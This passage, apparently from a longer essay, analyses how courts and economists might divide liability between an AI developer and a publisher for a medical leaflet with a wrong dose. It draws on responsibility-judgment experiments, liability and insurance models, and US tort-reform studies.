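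The diet case comes closest to an edited draft. The AI's plan was safe and included a warning for people with kidney conditions. The friend passed on both but added the advice to fast, which caused the harm. In one group of 54 answers to this case, 49 gave the company no fault once the AI was off the list, and the result would probably be the same under the law. None of the four cases involved a person passing on an AI's error, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would judge the leaflet.

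The participants were not typical jurors either. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. Participants read one-paragraph summaries alone, without hearing from witnesses or lawyers or deliberating with other jurors.

### Judging a person and an AI that work together

Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg tried to predict these judgments with a model in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*. In their simple driving game, a person and an AI share a car and try to get to work on time. The person knows which roads are closed, and the AI knows where the traffic is. Partway through, the person decides who will drive the rest of the way. Fifty participants watched 16 trips that all ended late and rated the person's and the AI's responsibility from 0 to 100.

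The trips came in eight pairs with identical routes. In one trip of each pair, a different decision about who drove would have got the car there on time, and in the other, it would have made no difference. Participants rated the person about six points more responsible when the other decision would have worked, although the range of plausible effects (about -1 to 14 points) includes zero. A formula combining whether the other decision would have worked with how natural it would have been had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings of the person. For the AI, a count of how long it had driven did better, with a correlation of 0.96.

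If jurors think about drafts in the same way, they may judge the publisher by whether a check would have saved the patient, and the AI by how much of the leaflet it wrote. Word count would be a poor guide to responsibility, since only one word caused the harm. The averages also hide wide disagreement among participants. The formula that did best overall was the best fit for only three of the 50 participants when they rated the person, while time at the wheel was the best fit for 21.

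Using an earlier formula, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) found that a person working with a far more capable system has little causal responsibility for the outcome, even when their formal role is major. The formula's predictions correlated strongly with what participants actually contributed and with how responsible they felt. But an editor can be at fault for contributing too little. A publisher that approves every draft unread adds almost nothing to the result, and a patient can get the wrong dose because the publisher didn't check.

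People's ratings may also not reflect distinctions that matter in law. In one version of Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking story, the developer's tests showed that its AI could attack banks, but it released the AI anyway. In another, the developer never ran the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both, although under section 8 jurors should consider whether a party knew about the risk. The user's behavior also differed between the versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge. When the researchers swapped the roles of human and AI, participants gave a human who chose to hack the banks about 94 points of blame out of 100, and an AI that made the same choice about 74.

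*What Makes Creation Human* reports research in which people held a creator less responsible as the amount of outside help grew, and this did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment about Robin's blog post, in which using AI reduced credit but not blame. Until someone explains the difference, lawyers for either company could cite an experiment that supports their side.

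### Mapping the whole chain

Some AI products involve many more parties than a developer and a publisher. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates other AI agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave an innocent instruction, the developer supplied a general-purpose tool, and the AI cannot be a defendant.

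Under one proposal, courts would examine how the AI behaved as evidence about the people behind it, without treating it as a legal person. They would use its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict results as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. They would then place these findings in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows linking developers, companies that adapt or deploy the model, users and AI systems. Courts would use this graph to trace and divide culpability.

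The safety features would be the most relevant part for the leaflet, because a model with no check on medical doses is evidence against its developer. A graph would also help if a software firm had adapted the model and a freelancer had approved the leaflet, because each side would have to state which link it disputes. But as with the weighted Shapley value, somebody still has to decide how much each arrow counts, and two experts could agree on every arrow and disagree about the weights. Mukherjee and Chang apply their method to five kinds of case, including car crashes, biased hiring and price-fixing, but not to a person who edits an AI's text.

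### How much precision a court can claim

A court can often be nearly certain who wrote the dangerous words if the draft was saved. A jury can probably rank the companies' responsibility reliably using ordinary evidence about what each company knew and could have done. But neither the formulas nor the experiments can show that the developer's share is 30% rather than 35%. The developer's share for the leaflet also depends on what is being measured. It is 61% based on added risk, 50% based on causation of this one injury, and might be 30% based on a judgment of conduct.

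A jury of 12 should do somewhat better than one juror. If individual jurors' figures typically missed the group's average by 15 points, the average of 12 independent figures would typically miss it by about four. But jurors talk to each other, and averaging cannot remove an error they share. Carro and Lagnado's participants cut the user's blame by more than 20 points when the story described the AI as two components, and a whole jury could hear the story told that way.

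The effect of an error in the percentages depends on the liability rule. A ten-point error costs the leaflet patient or the developer $100,000 under several liability, but under joint and several liability it usually changes only what the two companies owe each other. Rules with thresholds, such as Oregon's, require the most precise percentages, because a single point can decide who bears the publisher's unpaid share.

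Courts could be more candid by asking juries to choose from a few simple fractions, such as a quarter, a third or a half. A jury that would have said 30% might then choose a third, which would cost the developer about $33,000 more. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the 30%. Using fractions would also discourage lawyers from fighting over single percentage points and give them more reason to argue about what the saved draft contained, which can be settled with evidence.

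## Which rule makes developers more careful

Companies spend money to avoid damages they expect to pay, and the liability rule determines how large they expect those damages to be. Juries cannot reliably tell a 30% share of the fault from a 35% one, but in the leaflet case that difference determines whether the developer has a financial reason to test its model.

*On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2000) uses the usual economic test, that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Judge Learned Hand brought the same idea into American negligence law in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Both precautions in the leaflet case pass this test. The combined cost of injuries and precautions per job is $1,000 if neither company takes care, $750 if only one does, and $600 if both do.

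But neither company pays that total. Each compares the cost of its own care with the damages it expects to owe, and the patient bears any loss that damages don't cover.

### A publisher that cannot pay

The original publisher has only $100,000 to lose. Even at the highest risk, one injury in every 1,000 jobs, its expected loss is at most $100 a job, less than the $150 it costs to check the dose. So it saves money by not checking, however a court divides the damages. The developer then has to decide whether to spend $350 on testing for a publisher that won't check.

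- **Any edit ends the developer's liability.** The developer never pays, so it doesn't test. Neither company takes care, and the total cost is $1,000.
- **Several liability.** The developer owes $300,000 for each injury, or $300 a job. Testing would cost more than that, so again neither company takes care.
- **Joint and several liability.** The developer owes the $900,000 that the publisher can't pay, or $900 a job. It spends $350 on testing to avoid this, and the total cost falls to $750.
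- **Strict liability.** The developer pays for injuries even if it was careful, but testing prevents six of every ten. Its own cost falls from $900 a job to $710, which is $350 for testing and $360 in damages. It tests, and the total cost is again $750.

Under several liability, the developer would test only if it expected to bear more than 35% of the damages. It would not test if it expected a jury to assign it 30%, or to round that up to a third, but it would if it expected the jury to use the 61% causal share.

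Joint and several liability and strict liability lead to the same care here, but four patients in every 10,000 jobs are still hurt when the developer tests and the publisher doesn't check. Only strict liability compensates those patients in full, because joint and several liability does so only when the developer has not been careful.

### A publisher that can pay

Several liability works much better if the publisher has $5 million, because the publisher's greater wealth makes the developer more careful too. A publisher that skips the check now faces liability of $700 a job if the developer is also careless, and $400 if the developer is careful. Both are more than the $150 cost of checking, so the publisher checks. A developer that doesn't test is then the only careless party and owes the whole loss, or $600 a job, instead of 30% of it, so it tests.

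Joint and several liability gives the same result. Strict liability does too, as long as the developer can recover money from a careless publisher. If it can't, a patient the developer has paid in full has little reason to sue the publisher, and the publisher has little reason to check. The AI LEAD Act has this weakness, because it gives developers no right to recover from careless deployers.

Two versions of the superseding-cause rule also have different effects when the publisher is solvent. If any edit frees the developer from liability, the publisher checks, but the developer never pays and so doesn't test. If only a careless edit frees the developer, the publisher still checks to avoid owing $1,000,000, and the developer tests too because it can't blame a careful publisher's edit.

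| Rule | Publisher with $100,000 | Publisher with $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Any edit ends the developer's liability | Neither takes care: $1,000 | Publisher only: $750 |
| Only a careless edit ends it | Neither: $1,000 | Both: $600 |
| Several liability | Neither: $1,000 | Both: $600 |
| Joint and several liability | Developer only: $750 | Both: $600 |
| Strict liability for the developer | Developer only: $750 | Both, if the developer can recover from a careless publisher: $600 |

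A liability shield for developers whose users are professionals works much like the top row. A well-insured pharmacist would check the dose, but liability would give an immune developer no reason to test. The RISE Act's conditions would change this only a little, because they require disclosure rather than dosing tests.

### What the example assumes

How much the choice of rule matters depends largely on the price of testing. With the poor publisher, several liability fails only if testing costs between $300 and $600 a job. Below $300 the developer would test anyway, and above $600 testing would cost more than the harm it prevents. A developer that spent $3.5 million on testing and spread it over a million leaflet jobs would pay only $3.50 a job, so even a 1% share of the fault, worth $10 a job, would be reason enough to test. For cheap and obvious precautions, then, almost any rule will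 work except one that frees the developer from liability entirely. The choice matters more for expensive precautions, such as having pharmacists review thousands of sample answers.

The example also assumes that every injured patient sues and wins. Under joint and several liability, the developer stops testing if fewer than about 39% sue and win, because its expected damages then fall below $350 a job. Under strict liability the threshold is higher, about 65%, because a developer that tests still pays for the remaining injuries and so saves less by testing. But more patients should win under strict liability, because they don't have to prove carelessness. If 30% of injured patients would sue and win under joint and several liability and 80% under strict liability, only strict liability would make the developer test.

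Real companies also misjudge risks, and courts sometimes find careful companies careless. Companies worry about their reputations as well as damages, and some will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a large one. Under several liability, the developer could decide to test because it fears a single huge verdict, even though testing costs $50 more than the damages it expects to pay.

### What economists say about several wrongdoers

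The publisher's behavior is an example of the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell (1986) studied with a model of accidents in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) restates the main result that, under strict liability, judgment-proof injurers take less care than those who can pay in full. It also shows that some risk-averse injurers may instead spend more on care than wealthier ones.

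Liability can affect an injurer's behavior even when the injurer doesn't have enough money to cover the whole harm. If the developer tests its model, the publisher will check the dose once it has more than $375,000 to lose, because four injuries in 10,000 jobs would then cost it more than $150 a job on average.

Rules for dividing damages work best when everyone can pay. Landes and Posner showed in 1980 that joint and several liability produces the right amount of care if courts can see how careful each party was and everyone knows the standard. Each party then takes care because it expects to pay for everything if it is careless. In *Joint Tortfeasors* (2000), Kornhauser and Revesz found that neither joint and several liability nor rules that limit each party to a share are always better at preventing harm. Which is better depends on how much money the defendants have. The leaflet example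 fits this finding, since joint and several liability does better with the poor publisher and no better with the rich one.

*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) explains that the way the two parties' precautions interact also matters. Precautions are substitutes if one party's care is worth less when the other is careful, as when a contractor's close supervision makes a subcontractor's own care less important. They are complements if that care is worth more. For example, a mechanic's good work on an airplane achieves little if a colleague's carelessness will make it crash anyway.

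The leaflet's precautions are mild substitutes, because testing removes $600 of expected injury when the publisher is careless and $500 when it checks. For substitutes, Carvell and colleagues calculate that limiting each party's liability to its share of the damages makes both take too little care when courts can't observe care perfectly. Joint and several liability makes the party with money take too much care and the other too little. A patient would probably prefer a developer that tests too much to one that tests too little.

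### When the developer or the user should pay

In the leaflet example, a court can find out whether the developer tested its AI model, but customers usually can't. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a mathematical model built around this difference to compare liability for AI developers with liability for "operators", the professionals who use AI in their work.

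In their model, a professional such as a doctor chooses between a safe option and a risky one that pays better but might hurt a client. An AI advises on whether the risk is worth taking. When the AI is reliable, its advice is right, and when it hallucinates, its advice is no better than chance. Everyone knows the technology's initial reliability, but only the developer knows how much it has spent on improving the technology. The professional can pay to check the advice, which exposes some but not all hallucinations. If a client is hurt, the professional loses reputation.

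If the operator is liable, it checks exactly when checking is worthwhile, because it bears all the consequences of its choice. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it won't pay for the harm and can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the operator has less reason to check because it can pass the cost of a mistake on to the developer.

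The better rule therefore depends on how reliable the AI is. If it is only moderately reliable, human checking is valuable, and operator liability may be better, but only if it gets operators to check. Once AI is reliable enough, checking isn't worth the effort, and operators stop under either rule. Developer liability is then better because only that rule keeps the technology improving. In one of the paper's numerical illustrations, a check catches 80% of hallucinations, and the formulas put the switch to developer liability at a starting reliability of about 65%. (An AI that reliable is right about 83% of the time, because some of its random guesses are correct.) That figure depends on invented values and shouldn't guide a legislature, but the general shift from operator to developer liability as AI improves could.

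Good checking can also make developers less careful. If operators catch 80% of hallucinations, a liable developer saves only a fifth as much by making its AI more accurate as it would if nobody checked. De Chiara and colleagues show that better checkers can therefore lead to an inefficiently poor model. Making developers liable can also discourage some professionals from using AI. A doctor who cares about her reputation and knows she won't check the output may prefer not to use it.

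They also consider a compromise in which the operator pays unless it checked the AI's advice, in which case the developer pays. This resembles the rule that only a careless edit frees the developer. It encourages checking, sometimes too much, because operators may check only to shift the liability. It also fails when the AI is good enough that nobody checks, because the developer then never pays and stops investing. A court applying negligence could avoid this second problem by not treating a skipped check as careless when the check would have cost more than it was worth. If the damages are split, making the operator pay a larger share improves checking but weakens the developer's reason to invest.

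This changes if customers can see how accurate a model is, because they would then pay more for a better one. Operator liability alone would then produce good checking and good models. That is another reason to publish error rates by subject, and it supports part of the case for protecting developers who disclose them.

De Chiara and colleagues assume that both sides can pay in full, and note that the best rule would change if either couldn't. The leaflet's publisher can't. Its check of the leaflet is still worth the cost after the developer has tested, which would normally favor making the publisher liable. But this publisher won't check under any of the rules, so making it liable loses the developer's testing and gains nothing. De Chiara and colleagues also cite earlier work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, who found that it may be desirable to make a manufacturer cover whatever its customers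 can't pay.

### What happened when American states limited joint and several liability

Several studies have tracked injuries after states changed the rule. In *First Do No Harm?* (a 2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2008), Currie and MacLeod used American birth records from 1989 to 2001. They compared births in the same counties before and after a state changed its law, adjusting for national changes and each state's own trend. The reforms they studied stopped a patient from collecting full damages from a defendant who bore less than half of the fault.

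After these reforms, cesarean sections fell by about 7%, and complications that a doctor might have prevented, such as excessive bleeding, fell by 13%. There was no change in complications that doctors can't do much about, such as breech births, or in the share of babies with low scores on the standard health check at birth. Currie and MacLeod conclude that doctors took more care. Under joint and several liability, the hospital had often paid for a doctor's mistakes, and the reforms tied each doctor's risk more closely to their own conduct.

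The timing supports this explanation. A new reform usually applies only to injuries that happen after it takes effect, so doctors have no reason to change their behavior beforehand, and they didn't. But when a court strikes down a reform, the old rule can also apply to injuries that happened before the decision. Preventable complications rose in the year before courts struck down reforms, as one would expect if doctors anticipated the decisions.

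Carvell and colleagues (2012) studied accidental deaths in the United States from 1981 to 2004. They left out car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. Limiting joint and several liability reduced the remaining deaths by 2.8%, or 3.4% after they allowed for other changes to injury law. At 3.4%, a nationwide reform would prevent about 1,700 deaths a year. The reductions were clearest among children up to five and people over 65, and they grew with time, reaching 4.6% for reforms more than five years old. Deaths from car crashes and overdoses didn't change, which suggests that better emergency care didn't cause the reductions.

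In the American data, moving from joint and several liability toward several liability seems to have reduced injuries. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the leaflet's numbers, because in the example with the poor publisher, replacing the first rule with the second raises injuries from four to ten in every 10,000 jobs.

Carvell and colleagues' explanation is that a rich defendant that owes only its own share has a reason to bring the other wrongdoers into court and prove their fault, and even a party with no money loses time and reputation in court. If a lawsuit cost the leaflet's publisher $300,000 in lost business on top of its $100,000, it would have $400,000 at stake and would check the dose even after the developer had tested. Both companies would then take care under several liability. The publisher might escape that lawsuit under joint and several liability if the patient could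 collect everything from the developer.

The evidence is mixed. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd studied similar deaths and found no significant effect from limiting joint and several liability. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the fact that they treated overdoses separately and allowed for state trends. The economist Toshiaki Iizuka did find fewer preventable complications in a study of hospital records from 1994 to 2007, according to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*.

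Researchers also disagree about what cesarean rates measure. *The Differential Effects of Malpractice Reform* (Cano-Urbina and Montanera, 2018) notes that in one study, 31% of malpractice claims concerned a late or omitted cesarean and only 3% an unnecessary one. Doctors might therefore perform extra cesareans because they fear lawsuits, not because they feel safe from them, so the fall in preventable complications is better evidence that doctors were more careful than the fall in cesareans is.

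### Why the results may not carry over to AI

Doctors had unusual reasons to respond. Most carried enough insurance to cover claims, and their premiums didn't depend on their own records, so they rarely lost much money. But any payment to settle a claim went into a national database that hospitals could search. There is no such database for editors who print a wrong dose, and a small publisher may be able to close and reopen under another name.

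Hospitals can also supervise the doctors and nurses who work in their buildings, whereas a developer rarely knows that a particular publisher exists. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* reports that economists generally favor joint and several liability where one party, such as a main contractor, is well placed to monitor the others. They may prefer proportionate liability where the parties act independently. That counts against making developers pay for editors' mistakes. But a developer can influence editors without watching them, for example by designing its model not to finish a leaflet until someone confirms the schedule.

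The biggest difference is scale, because one correction to a model protects all its later users, while a more careful doctor protects only their own patients. None of the studies included a product that one company supplied to millions of users and could correct for all of them at once. The American reforms also appear to have worked by making the less wealthy party more careful, whereas in the leaflet case the greater risk is that several liability makes the developer less careful.

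A cautious reading of the studies is that limiting joint and several liability doesn't always make people careless, and can make them more careful when the other wrongdoers have something to lose. The studies do not show that a developer would test more if it owed less.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would get the patient paid, but it could make the publisher more or less careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that insurance requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and weaken it when they can't.

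Suppose the publisher must carry $1,000,000 of liability insurance and the developer tests its model. A publisher that skips the check costs its insurer about $400 a job. If the insurer can tell which publishers check, it can charge the others $400 more, and the publisher will pay $150 for the check instead. If the insurer can't tell, it has to charge everyone the same. A publisher that used to risk $100,000 of its own money then risks nothing, so it has even less reason to check. Under several liability, the developer would still find it cheaper not to test, so injuries would stay at their highest rate.

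Insurers could probably verify that this check was done by asking for a dated note each time and inspecting a sample. It would be much harder to verify that an editor had read a long report attentively.

Shavell also warns that such requirements can keep people with little money out of an activity. Some of them should stay out, because they profit only by leaving injured people to bear the loss. But if insurers can't distinguish a charity that checks every dose from a careless publisher, the charity may be unable to afford the premium.

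Insurance cover may be getting harder to find. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. A publisher whose policy has such an exclusion might believe it had $1,000,000 of protection and discover after an injury that it had only its own $100,000. In the leaflet example, the publisher would move from the right-hand column of the table to the left. If exclusions become common, the case for several liability gets weaker, because more editors will be unable to pay their shares.

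Exclusions could still do some good if publishers read them. A publisher that knows its policy won't cover AI drafts has its own money at stake, and an insurer might agree to restore the coverage if the publisher follows a checking procedure.

### What developers might do instead of improving the model

A developer can also reduce its liability by withdrawing a feature, such as answers about medicines, as Ramakrishnan fears. Similarly, doctors sometimes avoid risky patients to limit their liability, according to Cano-Urbina and Montanera.

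If liability drives the developer out of the market, whether patients are worse off depends on what replaces the model. Suppose the publisher would injure eight patients for every 10,000 leaflets if it wrote them without AI, and four if it used a tested model with no check. If the developer left and the publisher went back to writing without AI, injuries would double. Rubin and Shepherd argue more generally that liability may cause accidents if it makes suppliers withdraw products that reduce risk.

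Some withdrawals are sensible, though. When neither company takes care and any edit frees the developer from liability, each job costs $1,000 in expected injuries, of which the publisher pays only $100 and patients bear the rest. The publisher might then produce a leaflet that is worth $200 to it and almost nothing to readers. Under strict liability, the developer would have to charge at least $710 to cover its testing and damages, so the publisher wouldn't produce the leaflet.

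Developers may also add warnings because warnings are cheap. If a court treated a warning such as "check all doses" as reasonable care, a developer could avoid liability for almost nothing instead of spending $350 a job. The poor publisher wouldn't check any more often, because a check would still cost more than the damages it expects to pay. De Chiara and colleagues also note that disclaimers may remove some of developers' legal responsibility.

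Rules that make developers pay more are harder on small developers and may not make them careful. Suppose a start-up's model handles 10,000 leaflet jobs for publishers like the one in the example. Testing would cost $3.5 million. Without it, the start-up should expect to owe $9 million under joint and several liability. But if the company is worth only $2 million, it can't lose more than that, so skipping the tests saves it money. Shavell's judgment-proof problem therefore applies to developers as much as to editors. Compulsory insurance would force the start-up to take the $9 million into account, but it could also leave the market to a few large companies with less reason to compete on accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues assume a single developer and leave the effect of liability on competition to later research.

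Strict liability creates a different problem when a developer openly releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and run. The developer may earn nothing from a leaflet, can't see how people use the model, and can't correct copies people have already downloaded. It might owe damages for years on a model it gives away, and the simplest way to avoid that is to stop releasing weights. Researchers and small firms that depend on free models would then lose them.

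Exempting free models avoids this but gives publishers a way around the rule. The EU's product liability directive exempts them when companies supply them outside commercial activity. A commercial developer, unlike a free model's developer, has to include the cost of testing and damages in its price. The poorest publishers would have the strongest reason to choose the free model, and patients harmed by their leaflets would have the least chance of collecting damages from anyone. A legislature could reduce the problem by treating a company that sells a leaflet-writing service built on a free model as the developer of that service. That change would still not cover a publisher that downloads the model and runs it on its own computer.
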